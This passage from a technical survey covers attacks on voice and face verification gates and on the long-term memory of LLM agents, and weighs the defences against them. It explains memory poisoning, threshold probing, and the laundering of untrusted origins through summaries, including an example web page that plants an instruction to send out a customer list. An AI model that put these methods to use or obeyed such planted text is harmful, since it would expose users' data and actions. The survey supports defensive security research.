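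Checking the sensor makes injection harder. When a central server does the comparison, NIST requires the server to authenticate the sensor or device before capturing the sample and to receive the data over a protected channel. On an ordinary phone call, the service has no comparable way to verify the caller's microphone.

### Small computed changes

An attacker can alter their own photo just enough to move its embedding close to the owner's, without copying the owner's appearance. In *Similarity-based Gray-box Adversarial Attack Against Deep Face Recognition*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2022) studied attackers who could run the face encoder but might not have the owner's enrolled photo.

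Suppose the gate accepts any face within a distance τ of the enrolled photo. The attacker alters an image to match a second photo of the owner, which may be up to τ from the enrolled one. If the attacker stops as soon as the altered image is within τ of the second photo, it may be as far as 2τ from the enrolled photo. Continuing until the image is within a small distance ℓ of the second photo brings it within τ + ℓ of the enrolled one and makes it much more likely to pass.

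When attackers did not have the enrolled photo, attacks that only tried to change the decision succeeded 17.28% of the time, while attacks that minimised the distance succeeded up to 98.74% of the time. Minimising the distance succeeded 100% of the time when attackers had the photo, so keeping it secret gave little protection against this second method. These results come from two older face encoders.

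A similar method works on voices and can be combined with cloning. In the fuller *ASVspoof 5* evaluation, Wang, Delgado and colleagues (2026) tested Malacopula, a filter that alters fake speech to make a speaker verifier accept it. Adding the filter to converted voices raised the median error score by more than 0.1 among the better half of the systems with restricted training data, on a scale where a system that accepts everyone scores 1.

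A human listener may not notice such a change. When Chen and colleagues played people an altered and an unaltered recording of the same speaker, 54.6% of answers identified them as the same person, compared with 53.7% for two unaltered recordings. But about 85% of answers described the altered recordings that still worked when played through a loudspeaker as noisy.

### Samples that match many people

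An attacker who doesn't care which account opens can look for a sample that resembles many people, like the hubs that match many unrelated queries. If one sample matched 1% of people, it would have about a 5% chance of matching someone in a household of five and would almost certainly match someone among 1,000 enrolled customers.

*Who is Real Bob?* shows how much easier the attack becomes when matching any enrolled person is enough, although it did not search for such universal samples. With five speakers enrolled in Microsoft's Azure service, 26% of the altered recordings passed as the intended person and 41% passed as one of the five, intended or not. With stronger alterations, the figures were 34% and 57%.

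A service can ask callers for a name first and compare each voice with only the template for that name. An attacker can still try the same voice sample on many accounts, and a limit on failures per account won't detect this, so the service also has to count failures by device or caller.

### What the gate's answers reveal

When a system returns its score, an attacker can use it as step-by-step feedback, as in cache poisoning. Chen and colleagues used this feedback to alter one speaker's recordings until a system accepted them as another's. They succeeded in 99% of attempts on open-source systems. On Talentedsoft, a commercial Chinese service, they succeeded every time, with about 2,500 queries on average. With ordinary speakers, that service's false acceptance and false rejection rates were both only 0.15%.

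Their method also estimates the threshold. It starts with a refused recording, whose score must be below θ, and sets a target slightly above that score. It alters the recording until the score reaches the target, then raises the target and repeats until the system accepts the recording. The score at that point is at or just above θ. For one type of system, the estimates were within 0.03 of all five thresholds tested (e.g. 1.47 for a true value of 1.45), and each took less than 14 minutes.

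This method needs the score at every step, so it would not work with accept-or-refuse answers alone. An attacker who has a copy of the encoder and their own account can still use those answers to find the threshold, because they can calculate each sample's score before submitting it. If the gate refuses a sample at 0.50 and accepts one at 0.90, the threshold is somewhere between them, and each further attempt can halve the gap. Six more attempts narrow it to less than 0.01. If all users share one fixed threshold, the result also applies to the victim's account.

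Some attacks on image classifiers need only the classifier's final decision. They start with an input that already gets the desired result and gradually make it look like something else, checking that the result doesn't change. Against a voice gate, the attacker would need to start with a sample the gate accepts, so the method would mainly help to disguise a fake that already works.

### Hiding scores and detecting repeated probing

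Azure returned a decision and one of three confidence levels, but no scores. Chen and colleagues therefore prepared their recordings on another system and then tried them on Azure, which produced the success rates of 26% and 34%. Azure's speaker verification, which uses set phrases, was harder to attack. It rejected 190 of 200 altered recordings as too noisy and accepted only one of the other ten. *Who is Real Bob?* reports this as a 10% success rate, counting only those ten, but it is 0.5% of all the recordings submitted.

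Attempt limits stop long searches on a single account. An attack that needs 2,500 queries would far exceed NIST's maximum of 100 failures. Attempt limits do much less against an attacker who prepares a sample elsewhere and submits it once.

Repeated probing also leaves a pattern, because each query differs only slightly from the last. Chen, Carlini and Wagner (2019), in *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks*, built a detector for image classifiers that stores each account's recent queries as embeddings. It flags a new query if the average distance to its nearest stored queries falls below a threshold. The service then closes the account, and the attacker has to pay for another. The researchers set the threshold to flag 0.1% of ordinary training images arriving in random order.

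The detector's designers also tested it against attackers who knew about it. In an attack they call query blinding, the attacker transforms each query so that it no longer resembles the others, but can still work out what the classifier would have answered for the original. The detector held up against the versions they tried. This is limited evidence, because they designed the attacks themselves and because a detector that watches for repeated queries cannot detect a sample prepared entirely elsewhere.

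The 0.1% false alarm rate would probably not carry over to a voice or face gate, because unrelated training images differ widely while an honest owner submits the same face or phrase every day. A detector for such a gate would have to distinguish an owner's natural repetition from small deliberate changes.

### Spoof detection as a second score

A spoof detector also compares a score with a threshold, so it can accept fakes and reject genuine samples. In *ASVspoof 5*, Wang and colleagues assumed that 5% of samples were fake and treated accepting a fake as ten times as bad as rejecting a genuine sample. Because genuine samples are then 19 times as common as fakes, the rejection rate for genuine samples gets 1.9 times as much weight as the acceptance rate for fakes.

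The best detector in the challenge had an equal error rate of 2.59%, but it accepted every fake at the threshold set in advance. The organisers had expected scores to be log-likelihood ratios, for which the cost rule gives a threshold of −log(1.9), about −0.64. The detector's scores ran from 0 to 1, so they were all above the threshold. Two of the next four detectors had the same fault. Wang and colleagues (2026) greatly improved the best detector's decisions by converting each score y to log(y/(1 − y)), which is equivalent to raising the threshold to about 0.34 on the original scale.

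Recalibration does not help a detector recognise unfamiliar fakes. The organisers tested four of the five best detectors on other collections of recordings.

| Test recordings | Lowest equal error rate of the four | Highest |
|---|---|---|
| ASVspoof 5 | 3.3% | 4.3% |
| ASVspoof 2015 | 10.4% | 12.3% |
| ASVspoof 2019, injected speech | 16.3% | 26.6% |
| ASVspoof 2021, injected speech | 13.1% | 25.6% |
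| ASVspoof 2021, deepfakes | 10.6% | 14.9% |
| Clips of celebrities and politicians | 6.9% | 14.7% |

With any fixed threshold, at least one of a detector's two error rates on each collection would be at least as high as its equal error rate there. Older fakes aren't necessarily easier to detect. For systems trained only on the challenge's own data, the hardest attack to detect came from an older speech synthesiser that joins recorded fragments.

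Detectors have since improved greatly on the ASVspoof 5 recordings. *Neural Defend ARCAS 290M* (2026) reports an equal error rate of 0.14% and a detection rate of at least 99.9% for 15 of the 16 attacks, including those with filters designed to deceive detectors. Its developers did not have to follow the challenge's limits on training data. The detector in *Unified Shared Encoder in Spoof-Aware Speaker Verification with Hybrid Wavelet Prompt Tuning* (2026) had an overall error rate of 3.60%, but the rate ranged from 0.48% to 7.74% depending on the attack. An attacker can choose the cloning tool that the detector handles worst, so the overall rate may understate the risk.

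### Combining the two scores

The simplest way to combine the speaker check and the spoof check is to require a sample to pass both. If a clone passes the speaker check 80% of the time and the spoof check 5% of the time, and the two results are independent, it passes both 4% of the time. The owner also has to pass both, so if each check wrongly refuses 3% of genuine samples, together they refuse 5.9%, which is above NIST's recommended limit even though each check alone is below it.

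A system can also merge the two scores into one, but averaging them lets a strong voice match make up for signs of a fake. Suppose a clone scores 0.95 for matching the speaker and 0.40 for being genuine speech. The average is 0.675, which passes a threshold of 0.65. Using the lower score instead would reject the clone. One leading ASVspoof 5 team used the lower score. Another multiplied the speaker score by the spoof detector's score raised to the power of 1,000, so the result is high only if the detector's score is very close to 1. A detector score of 0.9999 leaves about 90% of the speaker score, while 0.99 leaves almost nothing.

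Adding a weak spoof detector achieves little. On an error scale where accepting everyone scores 1 and lower is better, the organisers' speaker verifier scored 0.687 alone and 0.681 with a standard spoof detector added. The best entry using outside training data scored 0.076. Results still depend on the recordings. The system in *Spoofing-Aware Speaker Verification via Wavelet Prompt Tuning and Multi-Model Ensembles* (2026) scored 0.0375 on one collection of celebrity speech, but 0.40 on ASVspoof 5.

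A single error rate for the combined gate can hide its weakness to clones. *ELEAT-SAGA* (2026) describes a common measure that puts ordinary impostors and fakes in the same class. If nine out of ten attackers in a test are ordinary impostors and the rest are clones, a gate that refuses every ordinary impostor but accepts half of the clones has a false acceptance rate of only 5%. An operator therefore needs separate false acceptance rates for ordinary impostors and clones.

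### How the rules changed

Biometric Update's *Biometric authentication accuracy bar rises, assurance levels evolve in NIST guidance* reports that NIST tightened the required false match rate from one in 1,000 to one in 10,000, partly because the technology had improved. The rules on fakes changed later. In a comment, FaceTec, a face recognition company, quoted a draft that recommended spoof detection but did not require it, and that suggested a 15% limit on accepted fakes. FaceTec asked NIST to make spoof detection mandatory and to allow no accepted fakes.

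The final text requires spoof detection for faces and lowers the recommended limit to 7%. NIST also changed testing under an international standard for presentation attacks from a requirement in the draft to a recommendation.

Certification is starting to cover injected signals as well. According to Biometric Update's *Kantara updates digital identity certification criteria for latest NIST revision*, the Kantara Initiative, which certifies services against NIST's guidelines, published new criteria in 2026 that include detecting injection attacks. NIST recommends that services check the sensor's integrity, but requires authentication of the sensor or device only when the comparison takes place on a central server.

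## Trust scores on stored memories

A trust score depends on a memory entry's wording, the channel it came through, its age, or a combination of these, whereas the memory filters described earlier measure how closely a new entry resembles users' questions. A memory system can use trust scores to decide what to store and, later, what to retrieve.

### Scoring an entry before the agent stores it

In *Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents*, Devarangadi Sunil, Sinha and colleagues (2026) built a composite trust score for an agent that answers hospital staff's questions from patient records. The agent uses one memory for all staff, so any of them could carry out the MINJA attack, in this case to make the agent act as if one patient's data is now filed under another patient's number.

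A candidate memory consists of a question, the knowledge the agent retrieved and the program code it wrote to find the answer. The trust score runs from 0 to 1 and combines these signals:

| Signal | What the system checks |
|---|---|
| Code safety | Whether the code runs system commands, opens files or contacts a network |
| Relevance | Whether the code addresses the question |
| Answer | Whether the answer matches the correct one in the dataset |
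| Re-execution (optional) | How the code behaves when it runs again in isolation |
| Wording | Whether the entry contains known poisoning phrases, such as an instruction to replace one patient with another |

The system stores an entry only if it scores high enough and has no critical failure. The answer check would not work in a real hospital, where nobody has the correct answers in advance. At retrieval, the system lowers each score according to the entry's age, drops entries below a cutoff, and ranks the rest by a mix of trust and similarity to the question.

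The researchers ran 101 hostile queries against the system with two language models. Each model served as both the agent and the guard that judged the agent's output. With GPT-4o-mini, 23 candidates reached the memory check, which rejected them all, with a highest score of 0.4. As a result, neither false nor useful memories entered the store. The evaluation traced only two of the rejections to hostile queries, so this run provides little evidence about whether the score separates good entries from bad ones.

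With Gemini-2.0-Flash, the system scored 151 candidates. It rejected 69, none of which scored above 0.40, and stored the other 82, which all scored a perfect 1.0. Any cutoff between 0.40 and 1.0 would have produced the same store. Of the 82 stored entries, 54 were hostile and 28 were harmless. Devarangadi Sunil and colleagues recommend better calibration of the threshold, but because these entries all have the same score, no cutoff at storage or retrieval could remove the hostile ones and keep the harmless ones. The 54 hostile entries also contained a marker from the system's list of suspicious phrases, so that check evidently did not lower their scores.

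### Lowering trust with age

The case for time decay is that old information is more likely to be out of date or corrupted. Devarangadi Sunil and colleagues also expected it to gradually reduce the influence of planted entries in a poisoned memory. Their tests could not show this, because the first run stored nothing and the simulated retrieval filter in the second removed none of the 82 stored entries.

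Decay also lowers the trust scores of true entries. If trust is multiplied by e^(−0.01) each day, a true note that started at 1.0 has a score of 0.55 after 60 days, while a false note planted today has a score of 1.0. An attacker who can choose when to write therefore benefits from decay.

*CAPTURE* (Hossain, Shayoni and Morol, 2026) reduces this problem by giving different kinds of belief different decay rates. The system stores what a personal assistant learns about its user.

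| Kind of entry | Decay rate per day | Days until half its weight is gone |
|---|---|---|
| Stable values | 0.01 | 69 |
| Preferences for one project or setting | 0.1 | 7 |
| Goals for one session | 0.5 | 1.4 |
| Claims in quarantine | 0.135 | 5 |

A stable value changes only after repeated strong evidence. Doubtful claims go into quarantine, where they cannot influence any response. A quarantined claim that gets no further support loses about 85% of its weight in 14 days, and the system then deletes it. The researchers chose the three main rates by testing different combinations on validation data, then kept them fixed. When the system learned the rates during training instead, they became nearly equal and the assistant followed fewer genuine changes. Separating the timescales mainly helped the assistant accept genuine changes, while most of the protection against poisoning came from a learned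 gate that decides what to do with each new claim.

*Weighted Memory Tree* (2026) ties the decay of an entry's score to use instead of age. It lowers the score when the entry is a candidate for retrieval but the system passes it over, and resets the decay count when the system selects it. The share of retrievals that returned poisoned entries was 0.246 with a plain sequential memory and 0.097 with the full design. A version of the tree without weighting reached 0.125, so the weights account for only a small part of the improvement. A planted entry that the agent keeps selecting would never decay under this rule.

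An entry's trust may need to change for reasons other than age. In the shared store that Bhardwaj describes, each memory records its author and the author's trust score at the time of writing. If an agent later turns out to be hostile, its earlier entries still carry the high score it had when it wrote them. An operator can search by author to find and isolate those entries.

### Correct memories already in the store

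Devarangadi Sunil and colleagues found that correct memories already in the store gave stronger protection, without any trust score. When the memory was empty, the attack succeeded in 62% of attempts on GPT-4o-mini and 53% on Llama-3.1-8B. With six correct memories stored, two of them about the targeted patient, success fell to 6.67% and 0%, respectively.

The agent retrieved up to three memories, choosing those that needed the fewest character changes to match the new question. Correct records that named only the targeted patient were closer to the question than hostile records that named two patients, so the hostile instruction reached GPT-4o-mini in about 27% of attempts, compared with every attempt when the memory was empty.

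Retrieving more memories weakened the protection. Attack success on GPT-4o-mini rose from 6% with three memories to 20% with five and 38% with ten. By then the store held four attack queries and six correct memories, so a limit of ten would have returned nearly all of it. Even so, the attack succeeded less often than it did against an empty memory, which suggests that the correct examples also influenced how the model used the hostile ones.

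The experiment used one pair of patients and one question, with 50 wordings of the attack. Devarangadi Sunil and colleagues expect real hospital systems, with millions of records, to be much harder to poison. But the size of the store may matter less than whether it contains correct entries close to the targeted question, in which case a patient the agent has never dealt with would have the least protection. Gao and colleagues enlarged two memory systems to 500 records, about 90% on unrelated subjects, and false memories still corrupted 39–44% of results. The larger stores also made useful memories harder to retrieve.

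### False facts and hidden instructions

Many filters look for text that tells the agent to do something, such as ignore its rules or save a message. *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (Dash, Ge and colleagues, 2026) calls attacks that contain such wording strong-signal attacks. A weak-signal attack has no suspicious wording. It might state a false fact that looks worth remembering, and an agent with a vague rule to save relevant information will store it. A false record of a successful task can work similarly, because the agent may repeat the procedure later.

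*When Agents Remember Too Much* shows that the wording of a hostile message strongly affects whether a detector catches it. The researchers sent an email assistant hostile messages in two styles, one giving orders and the other stating false facts or making polite requests. A ChatGPT model asked to look for hidden instructions caught 85% of the orders but only 6% of the second style. DataFilter, a model trained to find hidden instructions, caught neither.

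Karunanidhi (2026), in *Utility Under Attack*, tested plain false statements against Aegis, an open-source memory system with four stages of screening. The stages check an entry's format, look for passwords and personal data, apply fixed rules for hidden instructions, and in some cases ask a language model to classify the text. With all four stages, Aegis caught 83.2% of the hidden instructions in a collection of attacks delivered through tools, and flagged 3.5% of harmless sentences that contained suspicious-looking words. Without the language model, it caught 62.0% of the attacks and had a false alarm rate of 1.5%, which is the rate given in the abstract. All the attacks caught by this version were flagged by the password check, because the hostile texts happened to contain strings that looked like credentials.

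The same screening rejected none of 360 false statements. One of them, written as an ordinary question and answer, gave the wrong number of playlists on a user's music account. Such a statement is worded no differently from a true one. Karunanidhi argues that better screening of the text alone would not help, because the system needs outside information to recognise a falsehood. A screen can sometimes get that information from stored memories, by checking whether a new statement contradicts an older one. This works only if there is an older statement and it is correct, and it also flags every genuine change in the facts.

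### The margin in a weighted sum

If false statements pass the screen, the system can still rank them lower at retrieval. Aegis adds up several weighted terms for each memory, chiefly its similarity to the query and a trust value for the channel it came through:

score = w_s × similarity + w_t × trust + other terms

Entries from the web, tools and other agents have a trust value of 0, and entries from the user's own conversation have a value of 0.7. The value depends only on the channel an entry came through, not on whether it is true.

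Suppose an untrusted entry u competes with a trusted entry v, and their other terms are equal. The trusted entry ranks higher when

w_s × sim(v) + w_t × trust(v) > w_s × sim(u) + w_t × trust(u)

Moving the similarities to one side and dividing by w_s gives

sim(u) − sim(v) < w_t × (trust(v) − trust(u)) / w_s

The right side is the margin, and the trusted entry scores higher only if the untrusted entry's lead in similarity is smaller than this. (*Utility Under Attack* reverses the direction in the sentence that introduces the formula, but its numbers are consistent with the version here.) Aegis shipped with w_t = 0.15 and w_s = 0.60, so its margin was 0.15 × 0.7 / 0.60 = 0.175. Karunanidhi later tried w_t = 0.35 and w_s = 0.45, which gives 0.35 × 0.7 / 0.45 = 0.544.

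The false statements reused the key words of the questions they targeted, so their similarity scores were 0.32 higher than those of the true evidence. If the true memory has a similarity of 0.50 and the false one 0.82, the false one scores higher under the shipped weights (0.492 against 0.405), but the true one scores higher under the second pair of weights (0.470 against 0.369).

The experiment used 120 questions from LongMemEval, a benchmark that hides the answer to each question in a long chat history. Karunanidhi added three false statements per question, which made up about 1.2% of the stored memories. The agent answered from the 15 highest-ranked memories.

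| Memory | Accuracy | False statements among the retrieved memories | Questions where one ranked first |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 0.850 | 0% | 0% |
| Attack, no trust term | 0.300 | 20.0% | 100% |
| Attack, shipped weights | 0.317 | 20.0% | 87% |
| Attack, second weights | 0.475 | 8.8% | 2% |

The shipped weights had no measurable effect on accuracy. They moved a true memory into first place for 13% of the questions, but the model still received all three false statements among its 15 memories (a 20% share). The trust term can keep a false statement from the model only by pushing it below fifteenth place.

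The second set of weights recovered part of the lost accuracy, but it did so by suppressing almost all untrusted entries. With a margin of 0.544, an untrusted entry that matched the query perfectly would still rank below any trusted entry with a similarity above 0.456. In a history of about 250 exchanges with one user, many trusted entries may reach that level.

To measure how much the trust term could reduce accuracy, Karunanidhi marked the true evidence as untrusted and added no false statements. Accuracy fell from 0.858 without the trust term to 0.042 with the second set of weights, and none of the evidence reached the model for any question. The agent usually declined to answer instead of inventing something. In the main test, false statements still made up 8.8% of the retrieved memories under the same weights, so text written to match a question can evidently still be retrieved despite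 a penalty that removes genuine evidence.

Another test gave a more favourable result. Karunanidhi marked 18.7% of the memories as untrusted, although they were harmless, then added the false statements. The second weights raised accuracy from 0.317 to 0.700. However, none of the harmless untrusted memories contained an answer, so removing them also removed distractions. Real systems probably fall somewhere between these two tests. Karunanidhi expects the loss to be proportional, so a system with 10% of its evidence in untrusted memories would lose about 10% of its answerable questions.

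Karunanidhi concludes from these results that an added trust term has no usable setting. But the experiments covered only two settings, and a margin slightly above 0.32 might have stopped this attack with smaller drawbacks. That margin would have left little room for error, though. The attack made only one attempt per question and used no feedback from the memory system, so a more careful attacker could probably gain a larger lead.

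### Alternatives to adding trust

Karunanidhi proposes a quota on how many retrieved memories may come from untrusted channels, but did not build one. A quota would keep some untrusted evidence available however many trusted entries competed with it. The right number is not obvious. In this test, a quota of three places out of 15 would have changed nothing, because the attacker used three. A quota of one would have limited the damage, but if the true evidence also came from an untrusted channel, it would have had to compete for the only place with a false statement that matched more closely.

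*MAP-Graph* (2026), a design for memory shared by several agents, first removes entries that the requesting agent isn't permitted to read, then ranks the rest by multiplying similarity by trust instead of adding the two. Multiplying makes irrelevant trusted entries less likely to outrank relevant untrusted ones. Suppose an untrusted memory with the right answer has a similarity of 0.60 and a trust of 0.2, and an irrelevant trusted memory has 0.10 and 0.9. The products are 0.12 and 0.09, so the right answer ranks higher. Adding the same values with Karunanidhi's second weights gives 0.34 and 0.36, so the irrelevant memory would rank higher. Even with multiplication, an untrusted memory with these trust scores needs more than 4.5 times the similarity of the trusted one to outrank it.

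*When Does Belief-Based Agent Memory Help?* (Singh, 2026) examines how trust should affect an agent's beliefs after it receives conflicting statements. The system keeps a probability for each possible value of a fact, such as which database a company uses, and updates the probabilities with every new statement. At first, a language model estimated each statement's reliability from its wording. It gave confidently worded false statements an average score of 0.96 and hedged ones 0.25. An attacker can therefore get a high score for a false statement by sounding certain, which may also help explain the perfect scores that Gemini gave to hostile entries.

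Singh therefore capped the estimate by the trust of the channel:

reliability = min(channel trust, trust inferred from wording)

In a simulation, four trusted statements established a fact, and an attacker then sent up to 50 false ones through a channel with a trust score of 0.2. The attack never succeeded against the capped system. Without the cap, a single confident statement changed the belief every time. The cap worked up to a channel trust score of 0.5 and failed above about 0.55.

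The update rule explains that limit. It assigns probability r, the statement's reliability, to the value the statement asserts and divides the rest among the alternatives. With two possible values and an r of 0.2, the statement counts as four-to-one evidence against what it says, so fifty false statements make the agent more certain of the truth. For the same reason, a true correction from a low-trust channel counts as evidence against itself. In another test, the correct information came through a channel with a trust of 0.3, and accuracy fell from 100% to 54%. Singh's system also includes time decay, which moves old beliefs back towards complete uncertainty, but the main benchmark never triggered it.

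All of these designs depend on correct channel labels. Singh found that the attack succeeded again when the false statements came through a trusted tool that had picked them up elsewhere.

### A gate with two judges

Some defences did much better. *When Agents Remember Too Much* (July 2026) tested a gate for assistants that read email and calendar invitations. The attacker could send messages to the user but could not access the assistant's memory or the user's account. Without a defence, the assistants stored about 98% of the hostile messages, and around 60% of the attacks later changed an assistant's behaviour.

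In the strictest version of the gate, a language model gives each candidate memory seven scores from 0 to 1, with higher values being safer. If the score for potential harm is below 0.6, the gate rejects the memory at once. Otherwise it calculates

final score = 0.6 × average(sensitivity, source trust) + 0.4 × average(four other scores)

The other four scores cover whether the text contradicts existing memories, whether it contains instructions, whether anyone could verify it, and whether the assistant is likely to need it. The gate rejects any memory with a final score below 0.4. A second language model then receives the seven scores and information about the source, and looks for signs that the text manipulated the first judge. The second model does not receive the memory's text, which makes it harder for a hostile message to influence it directly.

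A message from an unknown sender does not automatically fail this stage, because only the score for potential harm can fail a message on its own. For example, a message with a source trust of 0, a sensitivity score of 0.8 and an average of 0.5 on the other four scores has a final score of 0.6 × 0.4 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.44, so it passes.

The gate let through about 15% of the hostile messages on average, even in the polite style, with three of the four language models tested. With Llama 3.1 8B, it let through 77%. After the addition of a screen that checks memories again at retrieval, fewer than 12% of attacks succeeded from start to finish on the three stronger models, and about 20% on Llama.

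The gate had little effect on ordinary work. In tests with the memory framework A-Mem, a score for how closely the assistant's answers matched reference answers typically fell by 0.01 to 0.04. The test week included genuine changes, such as extended deadlines, so the gate was evidently not rejecting everything new. The researchers chose the weights by intuition, and their attackers did not know about the defence.

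### A source-aware memory for small devices

Wu, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Forget to Improve*, built a memory called CURATOR for robots and other devices with little storage. The devices save lessons from past tasks and share them with one another. CURATOR ranks each lesson m by its expected value minus its expected harm, per byte of storage:

ρ(m) = (V(m) − λH(m)) / b(m)

V depends on how likely the device is to retrieve the lesson, how much the lesson helps and how far the system has compressed it. H covers the risk that a lesson misleads the device on a different task and the risk from its source. The source risk depends on where the lesson came from, how often it has reinforced itself and how much it resembles an instruction. The number of bytes is b, and λ sets the weight of harm. A device uses the same score to choose what to keep, what to send to others and what to accept from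 them.

A lesson with a value of 0.6 and a harm of 0.9 has a negative score when λ is 1, however short it is. This helps against poisoning, because attackers write entries that look valuable. The researchers planted four hostile entries per run and also tested versions with parts of the score removed.

| Memory | Task accuracy | Attack success |
|---|---|---|
| Keeps everything | 52.8% | 75% |
| CURATOR | 60.5% | 0% |
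| CURATOR without source risk | 60.4% | 75% |
| CURATOR without the harm term | 55.7% | 79% |

CURATOR also reduced the memory from 287 to 107 kilobytes. No attacks succeeded when λ was 1 or more, and accuracy declined only when λ exceeded 4, so λ did not need precise tuning. In a test with two robot arms and a shared hub, the source check reduced the success rate of attacks passed between devices from 64% to 3%. Attackers who disguised an entry's origin raised the rate again, reaching 30% with 15 planted entries.

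The source check relies partly on whether an entry resembles an instruction, and the attackers in these tests planted entries that did. According to the paper, genuine lessons from other devices also come from outside, but they get through because they look less like instructions and have not reinforced themselves. A plain false statement of the kind Karunanidhi used might look just like a genuine lesson, but Wu and colleagues did not test one.

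### Why the results differ

The successful defences could detect something besides falsehood. CURATOR could use a message's resemblance to instructions. The two-judge gate also stopped many messages without commands, but its first judge looked for harmful consequences, such as redirecting the user's email. A false claim that a colleague has a new address could do that. A wrong number of playlists would have no such consequence, so the gate could reject it only for contradiction, source or verifiability.

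The results also depend on the quality of the model used as judge. The two-judge gate worked with three language models and mostly failed with a fourth. The composite score for hospital records rejected everything with one model and accepted dozens of attacks with another. In each hospital run, the same model did the work and assessed it, so an attack that worked on the agent could also get past the check.

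Another difference is whether useful information came through the same channel as the attack. Karunanidhi's second set of weights looked reasonable when the untrusted entries were false or not needed, but failed completely when those entries held the answers. Counting only successful attacks would have hidden this failure and given a perfect score to the empty memory in the GPT-4o-mini run.

Hossain and colleagues prove that this conflict limits any rule that considers only how long ago something last confirmed the old belief and which channel the new claim came through. Let δ be the smallest difference that an attacker can achieve between false claims and genuine changes on these two features. It runs from 0, where the two look identical, to 1, where they never overlap. Against the worst attacker,

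share of false claims accepted + share of genuine changes rejected ≥ 1 − δ

If δ is 0.4, a rule that accepts only 10% of false claims must reject at least 50% of genuine changes. A system can do better by using more information, such as the whole history of the user's preferences, or by asking the user. CAPTURE does both and may ask roughly one question every 12 interactions. Hossain and colleagues compared CAPTURE with simpler rules on 480 simulated conversations.

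| Memory rule | Genuine changes followed | Attack success | Attack success when the attacker adapts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prefer recent statements | 85.7% | 51.6% | not tested |
| Accept changes only from the user's channel | 74.1% | 20.0% | 22.1% |
| CAPTURE | 83.5% | 11.5% | 24.7% |

Another model trained on the same labelled examples, but without CAPTURE's memory structure, held attack success to 15.9%, so much of the improvement came from the training data. The adaptive attacker had a copy of CAPTURE's gate and used it to choose the most promising of 32 wordings for each false claim. This more than doubled the success rate against CAPTURE but made little difference against the channel rule, which ignores wording. The remaining gap of 2.6 percentage points between CAPTURE and the channel rule could be due to chance.

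## Permissions that do not depend on a score

A system can base a text's permissions on facts that rewording the text can't change, such as the channel it came through and the rights an administrator has granted. Similarity then only ranks what the system has already permitted. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) gives the example of an officer who may read claim 4471, because it is in her queue, but not claim 4472. Two claims of the same kind may have nearly identical embeddings, so a similarity threshold can't reliably distinguish them, but a list of the claims in her queue can.

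### Access lists before the search

If the system applies the list only after searching everything, a single failed filter exposes forbidden results. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* rates this method as insufficient on its own. *Protection Is Not One Event* (2026), a survey of protections for document search, reports a test of row-level security, in which the database checks each record against the user's rights. Leaks between customers fell from 0.2% to zero over 1,000 queries. The difference is only about two queries, so the better argument for checking permissions before retrieval is that the model never receives text it would have to withhold. The survey adds that leaks return when a system has to infer permissions from ordinary language.

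Late filtering can also leave too few results. According to *Bounded Provisional Visibility* (2026), a system that needs k results and fetches αk candidates will return too few if more than a fraction 1 − 1/α of the candidates are forbidden. For example, a system that needs 10 results and fetches 30 candidates will return fewer than 10 if more than 20 are forbidden.

Early checks need more upkeep. If each text carries its own permissions, a policy change may require updating every entry. If groups have separate stores, anything they share must be duplicated. AWS's *AGENTSEC01-BP01 Implement memory isolation and integrity controls* recommends dividing agent memory by user, session, customer or agent. The authorisation layer then refuses any read outside the permitted partition, even if the agent requests it. *Isolation Is Not Confidentiality* (2026) describes newer designs that build the policy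 into the embeddings, for example by rotating each group's embeddings differently. These designs rely less on stored permissions, but they again depend on distances between embeddings to keep groups separate.

An access list controls who can read a memory, but it doesn't limit how the memory affects an agent that reads it. A user and an agent working for them are both allowed to read a hostile email in the user's mailbox, so the list doesn't prevent the email from influencing what the agent does.

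### How an untrusted origin gets disguised

*Securing LLM-Agent Long-Term Memory Against Poisoning* (Louck, 2026) proposes basing an agent's authority to act on where its information came from. But a memory's origin can get lost. Louck describes a web page that tells the agent to send the customer list to a certain address whenever someone mentions backups. The agent summarises the page in its own words and saves the note. Weeks later, a user asks about backups, and the agent retrieves what looks like its own note and sends the list.

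Summarising is one of three disguises in Louck's analysis. Another is an echo from a trusted tool. For example, a company's document search might return text that an attacker put in a shared file, and the agent would record the search tool as the source. The third is manufactured agreement, in which an attacker plants the same false value in several places so that a system that counts matching memories finds a consensus.

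Summaries lose this information even without an attacker. *Silence Is Endorsement* (2026) tested whether a claim marked as unverified kept that status. Five summarising models lost it in 10–13% of cases, and five models that compress memories lost it in 36–90%. Xu, Xiao and colleagues (2026) found the problem independently in *Memory Provenance Laundering in LLM Agents*. In one of their tests, only 8.3% of attacks succeeded immediately, but 99.0% of the stored memories presented outside content as the user's history or as an established procedure. A low immediate success rate can therefore hide many mislabelled memories. *Compaction Laundering* (2026) followed such attacks on released coding agents through to harmful actions. It notes that even agents without a memory feature can be exposed, because every long session has to compress its history.

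### Authority bound to origin

In Louck's design, a monitor outside the model labels each memory when it arrives, based on the channel it came through and never on its text. Memories from the user or a trusted tool may trigger a consequential action, such as making a payment, changing settings or sending data. The agent's own notes may only inform its work. Untrusted outside content can appear in an answer with its source, but cannot trigger an action.

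The label carries over to anything the agent makes from the memory. A summary of an untrusted page is untrusted, however harmless it sounds. The monitor also marks a tool's output as untrusted if any of the input was, even when the tool itself is trusted, so it doesn't have to track what happens inside the tool. This sometimes marks good output as untrusted, but it never marks output affected by untrusted input as trusted.

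Before a consequential action, the monitor looks at the value that matters for security, such as the account a payment goes to. If that value came from untrusted memory, the action needs one of two things:

- at least two independent trusted sources that confirm the value; or
- a fresh authorisation from the user for this particular action.

Suppose an email gives a new bank account for a supplier. The agent may pay without asking the user if the company's supplier registry and the bank both confirm the account. Ten more emails with the same account number would not count as confirmation. If either source doesn't confirm the account, the agent must ask the user, whose approval covers one payment of a set amount to that account. If the account changes between approval and payment, the approval lapses.

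Sources count as independent only if they have separate identities, belong to separate organisations or administrative domains, and do not draw on the same data. Two services from one vendor therefore count as one source.

### The theorem and its model

Louck calls a defence malleable if a disguise can raise the authority it assigns. If D(x) is the authority of a memory x, and τ is any combination of the three disguises, a malleable defence has some case in which

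D(τ(x)) > D(x)

although no trusted source or user has endorsed the memory. A non-malleable defence has no such case.

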